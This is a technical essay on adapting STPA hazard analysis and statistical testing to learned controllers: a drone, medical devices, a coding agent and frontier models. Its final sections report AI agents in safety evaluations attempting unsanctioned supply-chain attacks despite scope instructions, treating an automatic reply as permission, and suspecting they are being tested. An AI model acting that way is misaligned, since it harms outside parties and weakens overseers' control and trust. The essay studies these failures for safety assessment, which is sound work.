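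The usual fix is to analyse something smaller. For the image generator, Rismani found "use of the demo" too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. A boundary around making and publishing one specific output, such as a storyboard, worked better. Within that boundary, people have control through their prompts, the safety filters they apply and the decision to publish. For the coding agent, the company can approve a list of commands in advance and require a human to approve anything else. The list is then complete because the agent can't run any other command without approval, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. But the human approver is now a controller too, and approving the wrong command is a UCA that needs its own analysis.

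### Looking inside the process model

Autobrake's process model contains a value for whether the aircraft has landed. An engineer can find that value and check which feedback sets it. Linear regression is almost as easy to inspect, because it multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so anyone can see which inputs raise the predicted risk. People told Rismani that they could see little of what the image generator had learned internally, and had little control over it.

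This matters most for loss scenarios, where the analyst asks why a UCA happens. If a faulty wheel switch delays Autobrake, the team can replace the switch and remove that cause from the list. Tests on a network give only the UCA's overall rate, and the listed causes may be mostly conjecture. A score that gives credit for each cause the team has "addressed" could therefore count work that had no effect.

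DeepSTPA's answer is to analyse the network's insides. The braking system uses a deep Q-network, which takes the current state $s$ and estimates, for each possible action $a$, the total future reward $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ that would follow. It then picks the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Qi and colleagues list the gap between the estimated and true values as a separate UCA (UCA-5). They suggest several causes, including poor generalisation to new data and too few rewards during training. Their remedies include more varied training data and extra reward signals.

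In principle, we can measure this gap, at least in a simulator that can replay the same moment with each action. But its size alone is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the true value of braking is 10 and that of coasting is 9.5. A network that estimates 9.8 for braking and 10.1 for coasting will coast towards the obstacle. A network that estimates 13 and 12.5 has much larger errors but will brake. A score based on average estimation error would rank the coasting network higher. A better measure would be how often the errors change which action the network ranks highest, weighted by the resulting harm.

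DeepSTPA's labels could also inflate the number of UCAs. In the handbook, a UCA is a command in a context. Qi and colleagues use the label for a missing or wrong brake signal (UCA-3), but also for a convolutional layer (the part that extracts features from the input) whose settings make it pick up too little information (UCA-4), and for the gap in estimated values (UCA-5). The last two are possible causes of the bad signal, so a single missed obstacle could count as three UCAs. Anyone who scores a DeepSTPA analysis should probably move UCA-4 and UCA-5 to the loss scenarios before counting.

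### Rules that change after the analysis

Learned controllers can change without anyone editing a rule, whereas the Titan's faulty software would have stayed the same until someone edited the file. The insulin controller may keep adapting its doses while a patient wears it, and an image generator changes whenever its developer retrains it.

Rismani and colleagues found a recurring type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. They call this type unique to AI, which seems too strong, because the change in the Moerdijk catalyst caused the same kind of trouble. Changes to a network are harder to interpret, however. A chemist can compare two recipes for a catalyst, but an engineer who compares two versions of a large network will find that most of its parameters have changed and won't be able to tell from them which commands will differ.

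The change can also be sudden. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a company that upgrades the model behind its coding agent while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one, so the two stop matching overnight. The analysts had already identified the hazard, a mismatch between safeguards and model, using STPA. To describe how it could arise in normal work, they used a second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause trouble even if nothing has failed.

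Each test result used in a score applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Suppose a team retrains its network twice and runs 100 tests without a failure on each of the three versions. If it pools all 300 runs, it will claim a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the current version has had only 100 runs, which support a claim of no better than 3 per cent. Pooling is valid only if retraining left the failure rate unchanged, which the team would need to test.

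PHASE handles changes in the system by updating the analysis and recording each change at its place in the control diagram. For instance, a change in the model's outputs goes under control actions, and a change in how developers evaluate the model goes under feedback. DeepSTPA includes the development stages in the control structure, so an engineer can trace a bad braking command back to the training setup or the reward. Both methods help with finding causes, but neither specifies when an old score stops being valid. PHASE tells analysts to update especially when the control diagram changes, but retraining on new data can leave the diagram unchanged, so a team will need a separate rule for retraining.

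### Saying what correct behaviour is

The sepsis model should warn doctors before they would have suspected an infection, but this goal is hard to turn into training data. One hazard on Rismani's list is a training set with features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, the records might include an order for a blood test that doctors request when they are worried. A model could then achieve high accuracy on past patients by treating the order as a sign of sepsis, but give no early warning on the ward because the order comes after the doctor's suspicion.

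In reinforcement learning, the reward function takes the place of a written specification. Qi and colleagues list an incomplete reward function as UCA-1, with the developer as the controller who issues it. For example, a developer might penalise collisions with the car ahead but forget that braking too hard can cause one from behind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes the general case, in which the people in charge believe that an AI was optimised for a goal X, but its reward function expresses a slightly different goal X′ and the tests don't distinguish between the two. A good score on those tests gives no information about situations in which X and X′ call for different actions.

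People sometimes disagree about what counts as a loss. For the image generator, the losses include lost creativity, diversity and accessibility as well as lost efficiency, quality and reputation. In PHASE, analysts sort losses into safety-critical, performance-related and "sociotechnical" ones, such as loss of privacy or justice. They consult stakeholders, regulations and published lists of harms, and list at most ten losses.

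A broader list of losses makes it easier to notice harms that engineers would have ignored, but harder to score hazards. In the sepsis case, a baby's life and a doctor's time are on the same list, so a weighted composite could let time saved offset deaths. Ranking hazards by their worst loss avoids this, but it hardly separates them. All five hazards for the model's development, including poor accuracy, a lack of interpretability and inadequate checks for privacy and fairness, trace to loss of life or health. Autobrake's UCAs were also hard to separate this way.

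Tightening the threshold of the image generator's safety filter stops more harmful images but also blocks more legitimate work, such as storyboards. Tests can measure both error rates at each threshold, but people have to decide how many blocked storyboards are acceptable for each harmful image stopped.

One repair is to replace the missing rule with a limit on the error rate. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) does this for a system that reads weekly reports by managers at the Aerospace Corporation. One language model flags paragraphs with negative sentiment. Another compares them across customers and sends human reviewers any that are at least 65 per cent similar, as a possible shared risk. A rule that recognises every paragraph about a serious problem would be very hard to write. Instead, Crombie and Byrne turned the hazard "too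 many false positives are identified" into a required false-positive rate.

They then drew a control loop around the tuning of the model. The developer is the controller, the required rate is the control algorithm, the achieved rate is the process model, and the training results are the feedback. A measured threshold fits into this loop without any change to STPA, although it still needs a value, like the brake constraints in the handbook. The threshold may not catch another of their hazards, which is that the model misses a whole category of important risks. If nobody labelled any examples from that category, the measured miss rate won't include it. Their safeguard is a periodic review of the model by the chief engineer's office, which depends on somebody there thinking of the missing category.

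### Describing the worst conditions

A hazard leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, so analysts must be able to imagine those conditions. They can do this for wheel brakes because they understand why a wet runway or a crosswind makes stopping harder. The worst conditions for a network depend partly on its training data and may look harmless to a person. For example, a braking network could cope with heavy rain but miss a white van in low sunlight.

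The environment can also drift away from the training data. In one scenario from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the AI handles the new conditions badly, the monitoring does not detect the shift, and the people in charge continue to rely on safety procedures that are no longer valid.

Untested conditions can account for most of a controller's failures even if they make up little of its use. Suppose a team knows that a controller fails 0.1 per cent of the time in the conditions that make up 99 per cent of its use, but has not tested it in the other 1 per cent. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent, if the controller never fails in the untested conditions, to about 1.1 per cent, if it always does. More tests in the conditions already covered would not narrow that range much.

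The proposed repair is to limit where the controller may run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a constraint that nobody may give the AI problems beyond its "validated operational profile", which is effectively an operating envelope. The company must define and enforce the boundaries of this profile (SC-5a). If the AI goes outside them anyway, the system must detect this and either stop the task or switch to a restricted mode with closer oversight (SC-5b).

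However, developers still have to build the detector. Crombie and Byrne also analysed a concept for a system that finds faint targets in infrared images, with monitors on the network's inputs and outputs. These monitors also need training or tuning, so they have error rates of their own. Crombie and Byrne found that developers would need extra tools to study the monitors' statistics. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of the unfamiliar conditions in the example above and stopped the controller safely each time, the highest possible failure rate would fall from 1.1 to about 0.2 per cent. But the 90 per cent figure would have to come from tests, which can only include unfamiliar conditions that somebody has thought of.

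### How much of the method has to change

Rismani and colleagues conclude that the four steps of STPA carry over to AI, with adaptations that differ between kinds of system. Defining the purpose changes most, because the range of losses is wider and because they draw boundaries around processes, such as collecting data or using the output. Developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model is of limited use. Although the insulin controller acts without a human, it fitted the method better in this respect than the image generator, because it was clear what the controller controlled and when.

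The main change to the control diagram is that a component's role can depend on how people use it. The sepsis alarm only advises doctors if they may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same software then needs a different diagram, and a safety score from one hospital may not apply to another. An audit of only the model's accuracy would miss this change in role, as well as a doctor who trusts the alarm too much.

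Identifying unsafe control actions (UCAs) needed very little modification. Some UCAs were malfunctions, such as a pump that fails to release enough insulin. Others were bad design decisions, such as choosing the wrong clinical variables, or breakdowns in coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social context than on technical timing. The search for loss scenarios also worked unchanged, except for added scenarios about changing capabilities.

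DeepSTPA keeps the conventional losses, which are damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people. It mostly changes the control structure, but it also splits the "providing causes harm" type of UCA into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed actions. Both DeepSTPA and PHASE require analysts to include development, but Qi and colleagues look inside the model for root causes that developers can fix, whereas Rismani and colleagues mostly look at the people and processes around it. A score built on DeepSTPA would probably include measurements of individual layers, and one built on PHASE would include measures such as data quality, filter error rates and whether doctors understand the alarm.

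*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports even less need for change, since its analysts used standard STPA on the coding agent. Of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues, 14 also used the method unmodified.

The evidence doesn't settle whether DeepSTPA's extra findings matter. Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA analysis of a basic emergency braking system. They rate the hazards found by the earlier analysis as "partially" comprehensive and their own as "comprehensively" so, and they rate DeepSTPA higher on cost and complexity. These are ratings of their own work, without counts, and a larger diagram will almost always produce more findings. Counts might not have helped much. The coding-agent analysts used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, then grouped them into roughly 30 general ones because the originals were too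 detailed to work with. Crombie and Byrne give a total of 69 scenarios behind their UCAs, but the breakdown on the same slide adds up to 83.

PHASE rests on three analyses led by one person, who checked the hazards against published work and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's views affect the result, and suggest having several analysts compare their lists. These studies show that people can carry out STPA on learned systems and get plausible findings, but not that the findings predict what goes wrong in operation. A team with limited time should probably add the development stages first, since both methods support that, and examine the layers only when tests have found a fault that nothing else explains.

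### General-purpose models as controllers

None of the PHASE case studies involves an agentic system, meaning one that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) deals with advanced AI but puts it in the controlled process, under a human controller, and leaves AI controllers for later work. Its account of how the human's process model can be wrong is still useful. People may underestimate what the AI can do and build safeguards for a weaker system, or overestimate it and rely on it for a job it can't do.

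The June 2026 analysis of the coding agent does treat the model as a controller. A safety and security team oversees the agent and the software engineers, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The agent is therefore a controller of the code and a controlled process for everyone above it. The mismatch between safeguards and model is hazard H-4 in this analysis. The corresponding constraint, SC-4a, requires the safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. One way to write this is:

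$$S_k(t) \ge C_k(t) \quad \text{for every capability } k \text{ and every time } t$$

$C_k$ is the model's actual capability at task type $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest capability at which the safeguards still work.

An auditor cannot check this constraint from the STPA analysis alone. Suppose two companies have identical safeguards, control structures and lists of UCAs, but one uses a weak model and the other a much stronger one. The constraint may hold at the first company and fail at the second, although their analyses are the same. To tell which company is in breach, the auditor needs a measurement of each model's capability.

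The measurement is harder than measuring an aircraft's deceleration, partly because capability and safeguards have no common unit. A team might use the length of task that the agent can complete alone. Suppose reviewers reliably catch planted mistakes in up to two hours' worth of the agent's work, but the agent can complete eight-hour tasks in tests. The constraint then fails on this measure. Under SC-4b, the company can either strengthen the review until it works for eight-hour tasks or restrict the agent to two-hour ones. The restriction is easier to verify. Task length is only one capability, so the team should report a pass or fail for each capability rather than an average.

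A test result is also not the same as the model's true capability. If a model completes a task, it can do that task. If it fails, it might still succeed with a better prompt, more attempts or another tool. So the measured value $\hat{C}_k$ will often be too low, and the team needs a safety margin $m_k$:

$$S_k(t) \ge \hat{C}_k(t) + m_k$$

The tests that produce $\hat{C}_k$ can't determine how large the margin should be. Setting it takes judgement, or evidence about how much better earlier models performed when people tried harder to elicit their capabilities. The wording of the constraints reflects this difficulty. SC-4a refers to the model's "actual" capabilities, although only the capabilities it has demonstrated can be measured. SC-4c, which applies after a loss, bars the model from running again until the company has validated the safeguards against the model's "demonstrated" capability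 level.

A team could avoid the common unit by running the safeguards on the deployed model's own work and counting what they catch. This is probably the better test, but its result still depends on how capable the model was during the trial. Because the constraint applies at all times, either kind of result goes out of date when the company upgrades the model or connects it to new tools.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does not estimate severity or likelihood or rank its hazards, because the analysts had only public documents and thought such numbers would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to company staff who have incident histories and monitoring data. That seems right for likelihoods, but a capability test doesn't need an incident history, so a company could start checking SC-4a before anything has gone wrong.

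## Measuring safety constraints: tests, thresholds and checkpoints

A safety constraint has to hold every time, and no number of tests can prove that it will. Tests can only show that breaches are rarer than a stated rate, under stated conditions and with a stated risk of error. To test a constraint, a team therefore has to turn "must always" into something it can count. The team should decide how to do this before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust the choices until the controller passes.

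Senczyszyn and colleagues took a simulated delivery drone through most of this process. They modelled it on a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.0, with GPS, motion sensors and a LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures distance). The drone must carry a package through a forest and deliver it within 0.5 metres of a target, without exceeding 15 metres per second. Constraint SC-1 requires it to stay at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle.

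### From a constraint to a decision

For SC-1, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose what to measure. Here it is the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle during a flight.
2. Choose the test conditions, such as wind speed, the size and spacing of the trees, and the drone's starting position. These also set the operating envelope, because the results give no information about conditions that nobody tested.
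3. Set the threshold. The constraint supplies the distance, but the team must also decide how often it will tolerate a breach, for example on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000.
4. Choose a confidence level and calculate the number of runs.
5. Run the tests and decide. The controller passes if the data rule out a breach rate above 1 in 1,000, and fails if they rule out a rate below it. Otherwise the team needs more runs or a narrower envelope.

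STPA helps mostly with steps 1 and 2, since the constraint names the quantity and the UCAs name the contexts. The tolerated rate in step 3 has to come from the severity of the losses and the amount of flying. At ten flights a day, 1 breach in 1,000 flights means one about every three months, which may be acceptable over a forest but not over a school. (A release decision also has to combine SC-1 with the other constraints.)

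The penalty function used by Senczyszyn and colleagues relies on the distance that the drone's own LiDAR measures. If the LiDAR misses a thin branch, the drone can fly into it while the recorded distance still looks safe. A simulator contains the true positions of the drone and the trees, so a tester can record the true distance instead.

The tester should also keep the distances themselves, not only whether each flight passed. Suppose two networks each make 20 flights without a breach, but one stays a metre from every tree and the other often passes at 0.26 metres. Only the distances show that the second network has almost no margin. Fitting a curve to the distances would not give a reliable breach rate from so few flights. If the closest approach averages 0.60 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, a normal distribution would put breaches at about 1 in 4,300. But 20 flights can't show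 that the distances follow a normal distribution that far from the average, and one kind of tree that the network handles badly would make the estimate wrong.

### Cutting the mission into phases

The drone's network learned the whole mission at once, from a single reward, over 20 million simulated time steps. It was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Tests of whole missions would show whether the package arrived, but little about which skill had failed when it didn't.

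Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore test the mission in three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The same network controls the drone in every test, and only the starting state and the measurements change. For obstacle avoidance, the drone starts a fixed distance from an obstacle, with its target on the other side, and must reach the same distance beyond the obstacle.

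The RL-STPA method then disturbs the controller systematically. Its list of disturbances includes sensor noise, a field of view up to half blocked, camera delays, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The published results cover only wind and tree arrangement, and only in the avoidance phase, so they don't show whether the drone can land in wind.

Testing by phase takes few resources and shows developers where to work, but it can leave gaps. The phases came from successful missions, which rarely include a drone tumbling after a near miss. None of the three phases covers that state properly, even though failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre is one of the drone's listed hazards (H-3). The reported avoidance tests also could not measure UCA-2, in which the drone swerves when there is no obstacle, because every test had at least one tree in it. A team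 can find such gaps early by writing down which test could reveal each UCA.

### A perfect success rate with a broken constraint

The drone's perfect record in still air counted only whether it got past the tree, so it didn't reflect the breaches of SC-1. Senczyszyn and colleagues don't give the number of flights with a breach, but even one would be too many under the threshold of 1 in 1,000. A network that just met that threshold would have only about a 2 per cent chance of any breach in 20 flights. The drone therefore fails the example threshold in the easiest condition tested.

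After examining the flight paths, they attribute most of the failures in harder conditions to UCA-4, an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength, but again they give no count per UCA. A second constraint, SC-2, requires the system to detect a breach of the minimum distance and act to prevent a collision. Testing SC-2 would need a separate measurement, such as the time between the breach and the correction, and the results include none.

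The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, has to guard against the same mistake. In its tests of hacking ability, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following a set of rules. A model that breaks the rules may also find the string, so AISI researchers review the transcripts by hand before they publish a success rate.

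### Is the drone safe up to 4.5 metres per second?

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is "safe for deployment" in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The breaches of SC-1 already count against this conclusion. Even if getting past the tree were all that mattered, would 20 flights per condition be enough to support it?

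The usual way to answer is to calculate an upper confidence bound. For $f$ failures in $n$ runs, this is the failure rate $p$ at which a result at least this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{f} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

At any higher failure rate the result would be even less likely, so the tester rules those rates out at 95 per cent confidence. With no failures, the sum has only one term, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 20 flights this gives the figure of nearly 14 per cent mentioned earlier:

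$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The table applies the same calculation to every published condition. Senczyszyn and colleagues report flying 20 times in still air and in wind of 9 metres per second. The percentages for the other wind speeds are consistent with 20 flights at each speed.

| Condition | Successes | Observed failure rate | Upper 95% bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, still air | 20 of 20 | 0% | 14% |
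| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 0% | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 5% | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 45% | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 60% | 78% |
| Three trees, still air | 18 of 20 | 10% | 28% |

At the edge of the proposed envelope, the data are compatible with a failure on more than one flight in five. These rates are for a single tree, but the mission takes the drone through a forest. If failures at different trees were independent, a 5 per cent failure rate per tree would lead to failure on 40 per cent of flights past ten trees, and a 22 per cent rate would lead to failure on more than 90 per cent.

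The three-tree result is perhaps more worrying than the wind, because one flight in ten failed without any wind. Limiting the envelope to obstacles of uniform size excludes this result. But trees in a forest vary in size, so an operator who respected the limit could hardly fly the mission.

The tests are much better evidence that wind is a problem. The drone failed in one of 20 flights at 4.5 metres per second and nine of 20 at 9. If the extra wind made no difference, nine or more of the ten failures would occur at the higher speed only about four times in 1,000. These flights were enough to show the developers what to work on. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that real flight may differ from the simulator. Given those limits, the drone looks promising in light wind and clearly unsafe at 9 metres per second, but calling it "safe for deployment"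 is too strong.

### How many runs a threshold needs

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a tester who sees no failures needs enough runs that $0.999^n \le 0.05$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

That means 2,995 runs, about 150 times as many as the drone made in each condition. This is practical in a simulator. If one avoidance flight takes 500 time steps, the whole test takes about 1.5 million, compared with the 20 million used for training. The same test would be very expensive with real drones and real trees.

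A test that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. A network that fails once in 2,000 runs fails half as often as the threshold allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. Even a network that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 74 per cent chance. The team can instead allow one failure in about 4,740 runs, which raises the second network's chance of passing to 92 per cent and gives the same protection against accepting bad networks.

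But the team has to choose between these rules in advance. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740. The controller now has two ways to pass, so one with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass nearly 8 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5.

*Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch, describes a sounder way to let the results determine the number of runs. Pilditch notes that tests of language models often repeat every item the same number of times, even after the estimates are precise. The method uses Bayesian statistics to continue testing where the uncertainty is high and stop where it is low. In an example with 200 test items and ten repetitions, Pilditch reports that this removed 57 to 97 per cent of the planned trials. For the drone, the method would probably move flights away from the strongest wind, where the drone plainly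 fails, and towards winds of around 4.5 metres per second.

A Bayesian analysis would not much reduce the number of test runs needed to rule out rare failures. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it still needs 2,994 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A more optimistic starting assumption reduces that number, but the team then has to defend the assumption.

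All these calculations assume that each run is an independent draw from the conditions of use. If every flight starts from the same spot and passes the same tree in the same steady wind, and the network always gives the same output for the same input, 2,995 runs may be the same run repeated 2,995 times. Testers need to vary the starting position, the trees and the gusts, ideally in the proportions expected in use.

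Showing that a controller can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it can't. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes an AISI test in which a model has to break into a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but this hardly matters if the safety constraint is that the model must be unable to break in, since one success violates it. The test conditions matter more, because a setup error gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

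### Retraining at checkpoints

In RL-STPA, developers retrain the controller after a failed test, then repeat the analysis and the tests. Each round works as a checkpoint. After the first round, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalise the drone for flying too close to obstacles. The loop is a sensible proposal, but they report no results from the retrained network, so the study does not show whether it made the drone safer.

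The loop has no numerical stopping rule. It ends when the controller meets the safety criteria, but these do not include a tolerated failure rate, so a team under time pressure could stop after any round that looked good.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If retraining leaves that rate unchanged and five successive versions each take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent. A team that expects up to five rounds can keep that chance to no more than 5 per cent by testing each version at 99 per cent confidence, which requires 4,603 runs without a failure.

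Training on the test conditions can also make the results misleading. A network trained at 4.5 and 9 metres per second may do well at those speeds but less well at 7, or in gusts. Developers should therefore keep some test conditions out of training, and replace those conditions once they have used the results to change the network.

Each checkpoint should repeat the tests that the controller passed before, because fixing one behaviour can damage another. A stronger penalty for approaching trees might make the drone detour so widely that it never reaches its target (H-2), or swerve so hard that it loses control (H-3). If the new version brings back an old failure of this kind, the developers may do better to return to the previous network and limit the wind conditions in which the drone is allowed to fly.

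### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Unlike wind, an attacker searches for a network's weaknesses. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who feed false data to a medical device while it is in use. Its analysis builds on STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, and covers the whole control structure, including the sensors, phones and networks around the device.

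An attacker can often reach the learned component without breaking into the device that contains it. One of the products they examined, IDx-DR, screens pictures of the retina for damage from diabetes. The pictures come from a camera supplied with a Windows 7 computer, and that operating system has known vulnerabilities. Another, d-Nav, predicts insulin doses and can run on a phone, so an attacker could exploit weaknesses in Android to reach it. In earlier work, the same group examined 15 devices by hand and found 11 susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

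A random test and an attack involve different quantities. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs in the test and $A$ the set of inputs that the attacker can produce:

$$r_{\text{random}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{UCA at } x] \qquad\qquad r_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x \in A} \Pr[\text{UCA at } x]$$

The random rate is an average over inputs, but an attacker can choose the worst input within reach. Suppose one pattern of glucose readings in a million makes an insulin controller give a dangerous dose. A test of 2,995 random patterns has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, so the controller will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds the pattern can cause the overdose every time. Adding random noise to the sensors, as RL-STPA recommends, does not solve this problem, because the noise is very unlikely to produce the harmful pattern.

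Random tests are still worth running on such devices. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events involving machine-learning medical devices, in which over 80 per cent of the reports concerned missing or wrong input data. Bad data are common even without an attacker, and a random test can estimate how well the controller handles ordinary faults.

To test a safety constraint against attacks, a team needs to search for attacks that violate it, and STPA can help define the limits of that search. The control structure shows every path by which data reach the controller, so the team can specify what an attacker at each point could change. For example, a tester might have a week to try to cause the largest possible overdose while controlling the glucose meter but not the phone. The result depends heavily on the tester's skill. If the tester finds nothing, the team cannot calculate a confidence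 bound, because the attempts were not random draws.

It may be better to enforce the constraint outside the network. A pump with a fixed maximum dose limits the harm whatever readings the controller receives, provided the attacker can't change the limit too. Engineers can also inspect a simple limit much more thoroughly than a neural network.

### A measured rate for an AI agent

One of the coding agent's UCAs was running commands beyond the scope of its task. AISI later measured a narrow version of this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 28 September 2026. It counted how often a learned controller took a specific unsafe action in a specific context. An STPA analyst would want that kind of count from a test, though AISI did not use STPA.

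*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model has to solve a difficult hacking challenge. Its instructions list the networks it may attack. The public internet is not on the list, but internet access appears to have been switched on by accident. Most runs start with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The unsafe action is a supply-chain attack, in which the model tries to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project that its target uses.

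The test was a simulation in which another language model, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, wrote the replies to the tested model's commands. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, and set the tested model to its maximum reasoning effort. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Language models graded the transcripts, and people checked the grading.

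GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested in fewer scenarios.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Five runs of the same scenario are not independent, so 500 runs may contain only as much information as 100. Even then, the standard error on Astra's rate would be about 4.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar rates from the same evaluation: 32 per cent of 300 runs for Astra and 7 per cent of 500 for Sol.

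The rates may be too low because some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, often unable to solve a simulated CAPTCHA. With more turns, some of those runs might have reached the final stage. AISI's *Optimal stopping* makes the related point that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate what agents can do.

In the ten scenarios where early testing had found the most violations, Astra proceeded to an attack in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," reduced this to 4 of 49 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate with the added sentence could still be as high as 18 per cent, so the sentence helps but is not an adequate control by itself.

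The transcripts from the same ten scenarios also suggest a loss scenario. In 82 per cent of runs, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action. No operator was present, and the test software replied automatically that the model should proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated this reply as permission. A developer who runs agents unattended could remove that cause by changing the automatic reply to refuse permission, then measure whether the attack rate falls.

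None of this measures how often attacks occur in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the scenarios to make the behaviour likely, and Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it. Estimating the rate in deployment would also require knowing how often such situations arise and what share of attacks get past those safeguards.

A further difficulty is that Astra, unlike the drone, can reason about whether its environment is real. In the later tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may attack more readily when it believes nobody can get hurt, which would make the simulated attack rate too high. But its reasons for calling the results fake were not always sound. In one run, it claimed that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and was therefore fake.

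Some evidence from outside a simulation came by accident in July 2026, when AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and some of the models turned out to have access to the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows that agents sometimes act this way against real targets, but the rate of about 8 per cent can't be used to correct the simulated rates because the tasks and the mix of models were different.

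The rate can also change sharply between versions. In the later evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. A team that reused the old figure for Mythos 5.1 would overestimate the rate by a factor of 200. The new figure may also be misleading, because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that.

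## Ranking unsafe control actions with weights and expert judgement

An STPA analysis can identify 317 UCAs, and testing them to the standard of 2,995 clean runs each would take about 950,000 runs. Analysts also have to work out the loss scenarios behind each UCA and write requirements to address them. A team that can't do all of this at once has to choose an order, usually before it has measured anything, so it tends to rely on expert ratings.

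STPA offers little help in choosing which unsafe control actions (UCAs) to address first. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied it to the backup cooling of a spent fuel pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant, a fairly simple system of hand-operated valves and a pump. The analysis still produced many scenarios and gave them all equal standing. This is a problem for an existing plant, whose owner probably can't fix them all. Koivisto also noticed that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how willing the analyst is to merge similar causes, so a UCA with ten scenarios is not necessarily worse than one with two.

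### Risk priority numbers

Engineers have long used a risk priority number to rank failures in failure modes and effects analysis. They typically rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might get 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which ranks it below a moderate failure that gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

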